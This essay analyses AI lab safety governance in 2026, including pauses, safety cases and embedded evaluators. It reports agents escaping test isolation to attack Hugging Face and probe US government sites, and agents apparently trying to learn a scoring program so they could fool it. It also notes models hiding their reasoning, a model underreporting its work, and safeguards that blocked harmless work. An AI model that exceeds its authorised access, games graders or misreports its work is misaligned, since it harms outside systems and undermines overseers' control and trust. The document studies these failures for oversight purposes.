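OpenAI already had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but had not run them on these tests. It says the monitors it was using by late August would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach. The company had spent weeks improving them by then, so the July versions might have done worse. It had also run the tests without many of the protections it gives its public products. In a later test, the standard ChatGPT setup made a model more than 100 times less likely to attack the surrounding infrastructure.

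In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company explains that it had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on major training runs, because it considered those the riskiest. It estimates that monitoring costs about 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. Suppose, with invented figures, that a test costs 10 to run and monitoring adds 2. If a serious breakout would do harm of 1,000 and the monitors would prevent half of such breakouts, monitoring is worth paying for when

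p × 0.5 × 1,000 > 2,

which means whenever the probability of a breakout (p) is above 0.4%. Agents had already reached the internet without permission in May, so anyone who knew this would have struggled to defend a lower estimate. But the people who decided where to run the monitors may not have known. In that case they were ignorant of a risk that their own colleagues had seen, which can easily happen in a company that is growing and hurrying.

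The outside investigation doesn't explain why the warnings went no further. Wijk and colleagues concentrated on the agents' behaviour between 7 and 13 July, and both the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation were out of scope. OpenAI is therefore the main source on its staff's mistakes, and it concedes that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response".

### The first pause and the release of Astra

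Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped research runs in which its best models could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. The public learned of the pause only on 18 August, after it had ended. The company's largest planned training run stayed on hold, and OpenAI said that the new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays" to its research.

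Meanwhile, OpenAI had become worried about GPT-6 Astra, a model that had played no part in the attack. On 7 August it said that Astra had done so well in early tests that it could not rule out a "Critical" rating for hacking under its safety framework. OpenAI defines a Critical model as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a goal. OpenAI therefore slowed Astra's development. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggests that no leading laboratory had previously committed to slowing work on its own model for this reason, although Anthropic had withheld Mythos Preview from the public in April.

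The delay is evidence that strong results made OpenAI more careful. But the company had admitted its part in the Hugging Face attack only 17 days earlier, so it also had good reason to fear another scandal.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, confirmed the Critical rating, the company's first, and argued that the safeguards now reduced the risk enough for release. Astra refused 91.5% of requests designed to trick it into giving prohibited help with hacking, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also built tests from the hardest tasks in the evaluation that led to the Hugging Face attack. Sol tried to get into off-limits systems in 56% of these tests, and Astra never did. OpenAI restricted the model's most advanced hacking abilities to a small group of testers and began releasing Astra on 3 September.

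These results are encouraging but leave room for serious failures. If each attempt to trick Astra had an independent 8.5% chance of success, an attacker who made eight attempts would succeed at least once about half the time (1 − 0.915⁸ = 0.51). OpenAI had other defences, including classifiers and closer monitoring of suspicious accounts, so the real figure should be lower. The strength of the second result depends on the number of tests, as in a drug trial that finds no cases of a rare harm. OpenAI acknowledged that some risk remained, so the release looks more like a decision to accept the risk than a failure to see it.

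### The mathematical result and Pachocki's essay

OpenAI restarted its large training run on 28 August. It says it began training a new internal model, considerably more capable than Astra, on the same day, but does not say whether this was the same run. Over the next month, excitement and caution came in quick succession.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts its largest run |
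| 1 September | OpenAI rates Astra Critical and sets its new internal model to work on famous mathematical problems |
| 3 September | Astra's release begins |
| 5 September | The agents find a proof |
| 6 September | A computer check of the proof finishes, and OpenAI's chief scientist publishes an essay urging caution |
| 8 September | OpenAI announces the proof |
| 25 September | OpenAI announces a second training pause |
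| 28 September | OpenAI says it will not release GPT-6.1 Astra |

The proof concerned the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. Mathematicians had asked for decades whether a fluid's speed in these equations can grow without limit in a finite time, even if the motion starts smoothly. The question is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) reports that the answer is yes, at least when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* also treats the question as resolved.

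OpenAI began the effort after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the problems. About 10,000 agents worked in the group that found the proof, and executives put the cost in the millions of dollars. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) quotes Altman as explaining that "we were curious if ours could do it too". OpenAI said it would not claim the prize. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician who had been working on a related problem with an Anthropic researcher, questioned whether OpenAI had followed a direction it learned from their work. OpenAI denied seeing that work before it was published.

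Altman's curiosity is the clearest sign of enthusiasm for a technical result in the events of 2026, but the rumour he had heard was about Anthropic, a competitor. A Wall Street Journal article, reprinted as Hindustan Times' *How the Clash Between Money and Safety Created a Monumental Crisis*, describes OpenAI's researchers as "euphoric", calling each other and posting about their triumph. People at OpenAI also saw the proof as a victory in a commercial race, while both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. A researcher could have been delighted by the mathematics, by beating Anthropic and by the likely effect on the share price, and the article gives no way to tell these feelings apart.

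The effort also carried some risk. Four days after training began, OpenAI gave an unusually capable model tools for running code and let large groups of its agents communicate, less than two months after communicating agents had attacked Hugging Face. The agents could read a stored copy of the internet. OpenAI says it applied the same strict monitoring and isolation that it used in all its evaluations of frontier models, and it does not mention any escape in its account of the effort. This is somewhat reassuring, but less than it would have been before July, because OpenAI had also believed that the agents that attacked Hugging Face were isolated.

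Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, called for "extreme caution" in *An Alien Mind* (2026), a very different tone from the celebrations. He thought that no laboratory had solved monitoring or alignment (making AI systems behave as people intend) well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". His essay appeared two days before OpenAI announced the proof, so it wasn't a reaction to the public excitement. According to the Journal, the euphoria came around the announcement, although it could have begun when the agents found the proof on 5 September.

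Pachocki presumably knew about the proof when he published the essay the next day. If so, an extraordinary technical success did not make him less worried. It probably did not cause his worry either, since Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* that Pachocki had already signed an open letter in July asking the US government to pace AI development. Pachocki dates his concern to 2023, when early results convinced him that machines would become smarter than people. He recalls spending that night at the office with a colleague, thinking about how to alert others rather than about the impressive scores. He is recalling this three years later, but his account resembles Bengio's and Hinton's reactions to strong results.

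Pachocki went on building the technology and gave his reasons in his essay. He wrote that the best argument for training much smarter models quickly is that people will need them to defend against dangerous AI built by others. He also wrote that OpenAI was directing its research towards AI that improves itself because this was the only way to stay at the frontier. This is the argument from competition again, and it is convenient for a company that wants to continue, though Pachocki warned against using defence as "an excuse for recklessness". On the day his essay appeared, OpenAI also reported that its research organisation was using 3.1 days of work by AI agents for every day of human work.

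### The second pause and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 25 September OpenAI disclosed that it was reviewing several incidents from the summer in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. Hours later it said it had paused training of its latest models. The Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026) reports that in one case agents found keys for retrieving government data at the Department of Education. In another, they took public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere. None of these incidents appears to have exposed private information.

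Frenkel and colleagues report that, in the same week, OpenAI revealed that its new safeguards had failed to stop its latest model from getting onto the internet. A review of past activity had also found earlier cases that nobody had noticed. OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to have to pause again.

Both pauses followed incidents. The employees' emails, the behaviour seen in May and the alert in June had not led to one. The first pause came after an attack on another company and the second after much less harmful events, so OpenAI seems to have become quicker to stop. But by September the press and lawmakers were also scrutinising it much more closely, which could explain the change without any shift in how its managers judged the risks.

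Three days later, OpenAI decided to hold off on releasing GPT-6.1 Astra. According to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised scope and for telling users what work it had done. Jain described a trade-off in which a model that keeps going when a task becomes difficult is less lazy, but may also be more inclined to do things that nobody authorised. GPT-6.1 Astra was less lazy than earlier models.

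In April 2025 OpenAI released the flattering GPT-4o update because customers liked it, despite its testers' doubts. This time it held back a model because of the safety results, even though customers would probably have appreciated the improvement. Waiting may have been easier this time, though, because GPT-6 Astra had been out for less than a month and a release during a training pause would have been hard to defend.

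### Robinson's resignation and the November reports

David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, resigned that autumn after about three and a half years at the company. According to NDTV Profit, he had helped draft its safety framework and overseen the reports for 12 major launches. In an essay for The Atlantic, he argued that OpenAI's approach to safety "starts with unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". He objected in particular to iterative deployment because it permits failures, which he said would become more serious as systems become more capable. He wanted AI companies to learn from other fields that handle dangerous technology and, before building much more capable systems, to develop a better science of making models behave safely when nobody is watching.

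OpenAI replied, as quoted by Mint, that "we pause training or hold back models when we need to slow down". The company also said it was working with more outside evaluators and improving its real-time monitoring. The pauses only partly answer Robinson, because a company that stops only after an incident is still fixing problems as they arise. The decision to withhold GPT-6.1 Astra is a better answer, because OpenAI made it before any customer could use the model.

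Robinson had seen a dozen launches from the inside, and he criticised an approach he had helped put into practice. He may be right about the optimism, but optimism about fixing problems is different from excitement about a new result. He attributed the lack of humility to people who had "succeeded through their extreme confidence". Selection alone can produce such people. If 100 founders each take four gambles with even odds, about six will win all four by luck, and those six will probably trust their own judgement more than they should. An industry led by people like them would be overconfident about its safeguards even if the technology did not excite them.

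On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that more than two dozen sources thought the gap between AI's power and human control was widening dangerously fast. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models* summarises their two main worries: that reinforcement learning can teach models to cheat for rewards and get round restrictions, and that the most advanced models increasingly conceal their reasoning or give explanations meant to satisfy the people checking them.

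Some sources believed that the companies could fix these problems, while others wanted training to stop. Meanwhile, an Anthropic mathematician had used one of the unreleased models to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem in mathematics, and another, from OpenAI, had helped prove hundreds of other results. Staff could therefore know how impressive the models were and still consider them too dangerous to release.

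Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* reports that some employees feared executives had lost touch with the severity of the risks and would choose profit over safety. If executives have lost touch, distance from the models may be a bigger problem than enthusiasm for them. The concern about profit is the financial explanation. Both concerns are anonymous employees' opinions of their superiors, and IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn* notes that the report includes no response from executives to the charge about profit.

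On the wider question, OpenAI said that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even when doing so was costly. It had also delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to strengthen security, according to Business Today. Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, as the Hugging Face attack had shown, but a company that accepts it might either release such a model sooner, since keeping it back offers limited protection, or decide not to train it.

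### Testing failures at Anthropic

Anthropic has a reputation for being more cautious than OpenAI, and some of its researchers at first took the Hugging Face attack as proof that their approach was safer. In late July, the Journal reports, Anthropic disclosed that its agents had also attacked outside companies during tests. The tests should have had no internet connection, but Anthropic and an outside testing company, Irregular, had accidentally left one open. In September Anthropic reported another case it had missed, and said its models had shown a willingness to take harmful actions while pursuing a narrow task.

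Anthropic responded much as OpenAI had. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that the company paused some training environments while it added real-time monitoring and strengthened their isolation. Anthropic had earlier argued that there was no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safeguards.

OpenAI and Anthropic have different reputations but had similar failures, which suggests that OpenAI's culture is not the whole explanation. Google and Meta also disclosed escapes. All four companies were competing with one another, and all may have misjudged how readily capable agents would leave a test environment. However, staff at OpenAI had seen agents misbehaving and let the work continue, whereas Anthropic did not know that the connection its agents used was open. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee and a critic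 of the company, told the Times that the trouble was partly specific to OpenAI because of its poor security and careless training, but that other companies were not much better.

The comparison can't rule out enthusiasm, since people at all four companies may share it. But Anthropic's researchers drew a flattering conclusion from a competitor's accident before they knew about their own, which suggests that a company's belief in its own caution can falsely reassure it.

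### Deadline pressure and enthusiasm

The evidence for deadline pressure at OpenAI is much more direct than the evidence for enthusiasm. Reporters saw the employees' warning, and the company has admitted that it did not monitor the tests properly and failed to act on early signs. Altman and the researchers spoke of curiosity and excitement about the mathematical effort, but outsiders can otherwise only infer how people at OpenAI felt about their models.

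The executives' reported answer suggests they had set a release date before the tests were complete, as they had with GPT-4o. But the model mainly responsible for the attack was a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, so a release date can't fully explain why the company tested it without proper monitoring. Researchers may have been eager to see what it could do, or the company may have wanted results quickly to keep up with competitors. The attack also involved GPT-5.6 Sol, and staff may have used the same arrangements for every model in the evaluation.

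OpenAI's treatment of unwelcome evidence was uneven. In July the security company Hacktron showed that it could break into OpenAI's systems. OpenAI's head of security, Dane Stuckey, called it "pretty sad" that the researchers had gone to such lengths, though he later apologised and OpenAI paid them $6,500. His first response looks more like wounded pride than enthusiasm for a model. By September the company was searching its old records for escapes that its monitors had missed, which people who wanted reassurance would have had little reason to do.

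Wijk and colleagues, outsiders who examined the attack, took a slightly more worrying view of the agents than OpenAI did. OpenAI described attempts to look up solutions online as a primary driver of the attack. The investigators concluded that the agents were mostly trying to learn how the scoring program worked so they could fool it. OpenAI also discusses this motive in its report, so the difference is one of emphasis, but a model that deceives its examiners is more dangerous than one that copies answers. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI. The company could redact non-public information and suggest changes to their text, although they said it had removed nothing important to their conclusions without an explicit note.

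OpenAI's most impressive results did not lead it to describe its models as safer. It gave Astra its highest danger rating because of the model's skill at hacking, and the announcement of the mathematical proof said that further progress might require "more deliberate choices" about pace. An observer quoted by IBTimes UK thought that attitudes among people he knew at the laboratories had begun to shift in June, as internal tests revealed greater capabilities and more persistent models. This is one person's impression, but it fits what the November sources said.

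Enthusiasm may have had more influence on what OpenAI chose to do first. At the start of September, some smaller training experiments were still on hold for safety reasons, yet the company put thousands of agents and millions of dollars of computing power into mathematics within days of hearing a rumour. It learned a great deal about its new model's abilities, which is also useful for safety. But it chose the problems because they were famous and because a competitor might have solved them, and a team setting out to study the model's dangers would probably have started with something else.

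## Fixed thresholds, safety cases and outside evaluators

In medicine, trial registration and independent monitoring committees limit the effect of enthusiasm without anyone having to prove that a researcher was carried away. AI companies and their critics have proposed similar protections, which would also limit the influence of money. Most are still voluntary, so a developer can weaken them when they become inconvenient.

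### Thresholds fixed in advance

A safety framework protects the choice of safety standard from enthusiasm about a finished model, because the developer writes the framework before building the model. The developer can still argue about whether the model has reached a threshold, but has already stated where the threshold is. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which counted twelve such policies, METR proposed the idea in 2023 and a company piloted the first policy that September.

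METR notes that developers may update these policies as they learn more about the risks. This is reasonable, since developers wrote the early policies by guessing about models that did not yet exist. But a developer can also move a threshold because a model is about to cross it.

Anthropic made the best-known revision in February 2026, with version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy. It had previously pledged to pause development if it did not have adequate safeguards. Under the new version, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argued that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones continue and set the pace. Critics objected that a promise to pause is only useful when pausing would put the company at a disadvantage. The leading companies usually have close rivals, so the exception covers most situations in which the pledge would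 have mattered.

Both arguments have some force. If rivals would continue anyway, an honest developer could regret having promised to pause. But under the new rule the developer also has to judge how far ahead of rivals it is, and people who want to continue can easily convince themselves that one is close behind.

Version 3.0 also took effect at an awkward time, on 24 February, the day Anthropic's staff began using an early version of Mythos Preview. The company had presumably been working on the revision for some time, so the timing doesn't show that it changed the rules to suit the model. But early signs in training had already suggested that the model would be very capable, so Anthropic wrote the new rules with some idea of what was coming. When it withheld Mythos Preview six weeks later, its managers were more cautious than the new rules required.

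OpenAI has also revised its framework, removing persuasion from its tracked risks in April 2025. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the company began rewriting the whole document in August 2026. The timing looks suspicious because Astra was approaching the highest danger rating, although OpenAI was also tightening its security and holding back its largest training run. A revision is most suspect when it lifts a restriction that would have applied to a model the developer already has.

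### Claims, arguments and evidence

A threshold doesn't help if the developer misreads the test results. Safety cases are meant to guard against errors in reasoning from evidence to conclusion. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces them to safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes them as one way for AI developers to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy.

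Barrett and colleagues work through a safety case whose main claim is that releasing an AI system does not pose an unacceptable cyber risk. Two narrower claims support it: that the system would not make conventional attackers more dangerous even without safeguards, and that it poses no risk of new kinds of attack. The developer divides these claims further until each part rests on evidence such as a test result. Critics can then challenge a particular part. For example, if they find signs that a company might not follow its own emergency procedure, a successful drill of that procedure no longer supports the claim that it would work in a real emergency.

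This is an "inability" argument, because it relies on the model being too weak to do harm. If a model is strong enough to do harm, its developer has to argue that the controls will hold or that the model can be trusted. OpenAI has to make one of these arguments for Astra, because it has rated the model Critical for hacking.

Even a fairly short argument needs very strong parts. Barrett and colleagues examined a fragment with seven components, all of which had to be true. If the components are independent, the confidence in the whole is the product of the confidence in each, so 95% overall requires

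0.95^(1/7) = 0.993, or 99.3% for each component.

Suppose a team claims 99.3% confidence in each of the seven parts of a safety case when 95% would be accurate. Each error looks small, but the team reports 95% confidence in the whole case when the accurate figure is 0.95⁷, or about 70%. Several separate arguments for the same claim would make the case less fragile.

Giving a safety argument a structure does not stop its writers from wanting a particular answer. Barrett and colleagues regard writing a safety case as itself motivated reasoning. Their remedy is to let the developers build the strongest case they can, then appoint other people to find its flaws. The developers first look for weaknesses themselves, then colleagues who did not write the case challenge it, and then outside organisations do the same. The developers revise the case after each round. Barrett and colleagues compare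 this to a trial, in which the biases of defence and prosecution "cancel each other out", or at least largely correct each other.

### When opposed biases cancel

Suppose the true probability of serious harm is 1.5%. The developers put it at 1.05%, which is 30% too low, and the challengers put it at 1.95%, which is 30% too high. A manager who averages the two gets the right answer. The average falls to 1.35% if the challengers exaggerate by only 10%, or if they exaggerate by 30% but the manager gives the developers' figure twice as much weight.

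The biases therefore cancel only if they are about equally strong and the person deciding between them is impartial. A court has an independent judge, but the decision at an AI company may well fall to a manager who has spent a year waiting for the launch. When OpenAI's testers felt that the GPT-4o update was slightly off, managers heard the objection and released the update anyway. Challengers also need evidence comparable to the developers'. If the developers design all the tests, challengers can criticise only those tests.

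Giving the two sides opposed motives does not correct errors they share. For example, in early July 2026, a developer and a challenger at OpenAI might both have assumed that the agents in the company's hacking tests could not reach the internet. Averaging their estimates would not have removed that error.

Challengers can still be useful even if opposing biases don't cancel out, because a flaw that anyone can check counts regardless of the bias of whoever found it. Barrett and colleagues cite an outside review of a missile defence system that found a risk of accidental launch. Someone involved attributed this partly to the reviewers having no strong bias towards confirming that the system was safe. That supports using people without a stake, but it isn't evidence that an opposite bias is better than none.

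Barrett and colleagues also tried replacing human judges with a panel of 50 simulated experts, all run on the same small OpenAI model. The panel estimated a 66% probability that evaluators would bias their tests under pressure, and its answers varied little when the researchers repeated the exercise. But 50 copies of one model may share the same errors, so this consistency is only weak evidence that the answers are accurate.

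### OpenAI's safety cases for training

Developers usually discuss safety cases in connection with release, but the Hugging Face attack happened before release. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases "an aspirational north star" because AI systems are harder to analyse than aircraft or nuclear plants.

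*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (卜) describes a procedure close to the one Barrett and colleagues recommend. Someone from another team looks for weaknesses in the safety case and writes a dissenting report with a separate estimate of the risk. The training team has to answer that report. Senior leaders, including a head of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run.

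Giving each reviewer a veto is powerful if the reviewers' errors are independent. If each of three reviewers would wrongly approve 30% of dangerous runs, all three would approve only 0.3³, or 2.7%, of them. But if the reviewers share the same enthusiasm or depend on the same faulty test, the share of dangerous runs that gets through rises towards 30%. Vetoes also cause more false alarms. If each reviewer would wrongly stop 10% of safe runs, and their errors are independent, the three together would stop about 27%.

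Another rule would pause training automatically if nobody responded to an urgent alert in time. This would not have prevented the Hugging Face attack, because staff responded to the 27 June alert but let the evaluation continue. A further rule might have worked better, since it requires the company to be ready to pause related training as soon as a new problem undermines the safety case. Agents moving through a network they were supposed to be isolated from would surely count as such a problem. However, the alert came from an evaluation, so the company would have to apply the rule to evaluations as well as training runs.

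In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, said he didn't know whether the proposal would be enough, but that it would be "miles ahead" of existing practice if OpenAI carried it out fully. On 18 November 2026, OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk* that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements were slowing releases. It also said that it now monitored all internal use of frontier models with tools, which it had not done for the tests in July. These are the company's own statements, and outsiders have had little chance to examine the safety cases.

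### Evaluators inside the companies

With an outside evaluator, someone other than the developer makes the estimate. On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed the company to letting independent evaluators work inside it. Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same and spoke of "employee-like access". If Tetlock's experiments on accountability apply here, permanent access should reduce bias more than a late review, because developers would expect scrutiny from the start.

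Anthropic moved first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that a team from METR had begun work. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that the team has six members, with tools roughly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic also has evaluators with fewer rights. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three levels, the lowest of which includes SecureBio, a nonprofit that needs Anthropic's permission to publish its narrow reviews of biological risk.

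OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors on 16 November: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Their terms differ from each other and from METR's terms at Anthropic.

| Arrangement | What evaluators can see | Talking to staff | Publishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Internal systems, much as the company's risk team does | Anthropic encourages staff to share information freely | No approval needed; Anthropic can ask for narrow redactions |
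| Apollo at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Staff whom OpenAI has approved; others only after telling OpenAI | OpenAI can redact confidential material, but not because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI | A handful of models, selected tests and safety-case documents, for six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | OpenAI can redact non-public material; nothing about internal-only models |

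Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded a safety research group called Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor has access to OpenAI's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise.

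The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is the most serious restriction. OpenAI never meant to release the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack. If Transluce found similar behaviour in such a model, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the full findings, but not the public. Apollo can publish what an employee tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. Apollo might therefore never be able to publish a warning like the two employees' emails about poor monitoring, although it can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

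METR's team at OpenAI will study the company's largest reinforcement learning run and can set its own priorities within that run. Even with generous access, outside evaluators leave much of the material unread. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," security specialist Jacob Krell says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. The outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered much worse than a human researcher's. They were at first allowed only two days on site, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI.

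### Who the evaluators depend on

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer, so Anthropic says that evaluators should not hold shares in the companies they assess. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot, apart from computing power, equipment and office space. Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main audience will be OpenAI's own researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire declined, which suggests it values its independence.

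An evaluator that refuses fees still depends on the company for access. Transluce hopes to return in early 2027 for a fuller assessment, and OpenAI decides what Transluce may see. An evaluator in that position might reasonably worry that embarrassing the company in its first report would reduce its access for the second. Transluce has promised to publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused, which would make it harder for OpenAI to refuse quietly. Companies can also influence what an evaluator publishes. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, the participating companies approved which of their non-public information METR could disclose.

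A company can also influence a report through its timing. Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI's principles for assessors include time to fix problems before publication. This delay is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit, but it also means the public may hear about a danger only after the company has acted on it, possibly after a release.

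Political pressure has produced further promises. On 29 September Donald Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" rather than legally enforceable. A company that makes several voluntary promises can choose which one to be judged by. When OpenAI presented its four assessors as support for its commitments under the accord, Mowshowitz noticed that it did not mention Altman's stronger promise of 12 September.

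An audit law, such as Illinois's, makes outside review more dependable, because a company can't withdraw from a legal duty when a competitor catches up. Compulsory audits can still be weak if the company chooses an agreeable auditor or selects what the auditor sees.

### The dismissed researchers

Outsiders often depend on employees to tell them where to look. In early October 2026 it emerged that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack. Mowshowitz writes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that all three had publicly expressed alarm about AI or OpenAI.

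OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement printed in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, the company referred to a breach "beyond what's outlined in the letter they published" but did not say what it was. It also said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns.

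The researchers dispute the company's account. Korbak says OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. He believes the real reason was his warnings that people were losing the ability to monitor what AI agents think. Balesni says the company told him he spoke too much to outside safety organisations, and he denies leaking its intellectual property, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). In an open letter, described in Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter*, the three said they had coordinated their outside contacts with board members and senior executives. Wang had also told an executive when she accidentally opened a sensitive email.

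Outsiders can't tell which account is right. OpenAI may have evidence that it can't publish without exposing the same sensitive information, and dismissed employees have reason to prefer an explanation that reflects well on them. But OpenAI also benefits from keeping the charge vague, because nobody can then check it. According to Mediafax, a research manager at OpenAI wrote in an internal note that he fully agreed with the letter's recommendations. These included keeping the promise to embed outside auditors and preserving people's ability to monitor frontier models.

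The dismissals could silence other employees even if OpenAI was right about these three, because colleagues who don't know what is permitted will avoid saying even some things that are. If 20 employees see signs of a problem and each has an independent 10% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 88%. If fear halves each person's chance to 5%, the chance of any report falls to 64%. A developer that wants to learn of dangers early therefore has a reason to explain such dismissals more fully than it otherwise would.

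### Common limits

Anthropic said it dropped its pledge because a company that stops alone may achieve little, and none of these protections deals with that problem. On 22 November Pachocki proposed that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Altman endorsed the idea. Bloomberg's *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reports that Pachocki thinks AI could speed up its own development as soon as 2027, faster than researchers improve their monitoring.

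In the earlier calculation about competition, one company's restraint prevented harm of only 7.5 because a rival might go ahead. If every developer kept to the limit, their joint restraint would prevent the full 15, which exceeds the benefit of 10. Each would then have a good reason to hold back, as long as it trusted the others to do the same.

Pachocki suggested basing the limits partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model gives a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). If p₁ to pₙ are the probabilities it gave to the n tokens that actually came next, then

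loss = −(ln p₁ + ... + ln pₙ) ÷ n, and perplexity = e^loss.

A perplexity of 2 means the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that, on a fixed sample of OpenAI's internal code, GPT-3.5 had a loss of 0.99 and GPT-4 a loss of 0.91. If these use natural logarithms, the perplexities are about 2.7 and 2.5. Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear at losses of 0.68 to 0.70, a perplexity of about 2, but he doesn't know what they would be and has not proposed this range as the limit.

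Perplexity suits a limit set in advance because a developer can measure it before anyone has seen an impressive demonstration. But it doesn't measure danger directly. Companies use different data, so their figures are hard to compare, and a figure measured before post-training doesn't reflect any capability that post-training adds. Pachocki therefore wants to combine perplexity with other measures. He did not say where the first limit should be or when it would apply. Choosing it would bring back the original problem, since companies would be tempted to favour a limit just beyond their own next model.

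### What delay costs

Enthusiasts object that caution can also be a mistake. A safer release next year doesn't help someone who needs the model this year, and Pachocki himself has argued that people will need advanced AI to defend against dangerous systems built by others. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes a later post in which OpenAI says its own pauses hurt it competitively.

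Suppose a model has a 90% chance of being safe, with a benefit of 10, and a 10% chance of being unsafe, with a net harm of 50. Releasing it immediately has an expected value of 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50, or 4. If further tests would identify an unsafe model with certainty, testing first has an expected value of 9 minus the loss from the delay. Testing is therefore worthwhile if that loss is less than 5. If the loss is 6, the developer should release the model now. But a reviewer who overestimates the chance of danger at 20% would expect a loss of 2 from immediate release and a gain of 2 from testing, and would wrongly insist on the delay.

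Reviewers have reasons to be too cautious. The public may blame them for allowing a disaster but will rarely notice if they delay a benefit. The affect heuristic can also bias them towards caution. In the replication by Efendic and colleagues, bad news about risks lowered people's ratings of benefits more than good news about benefits lowered their ratings of risk. Someone who studies a model's dangers every day may therefore undervalue its benefits. OpenAI's caution about GPT-2 turned out to be largely unnecessary, and Fable 5's safeguards blocked harmless work.

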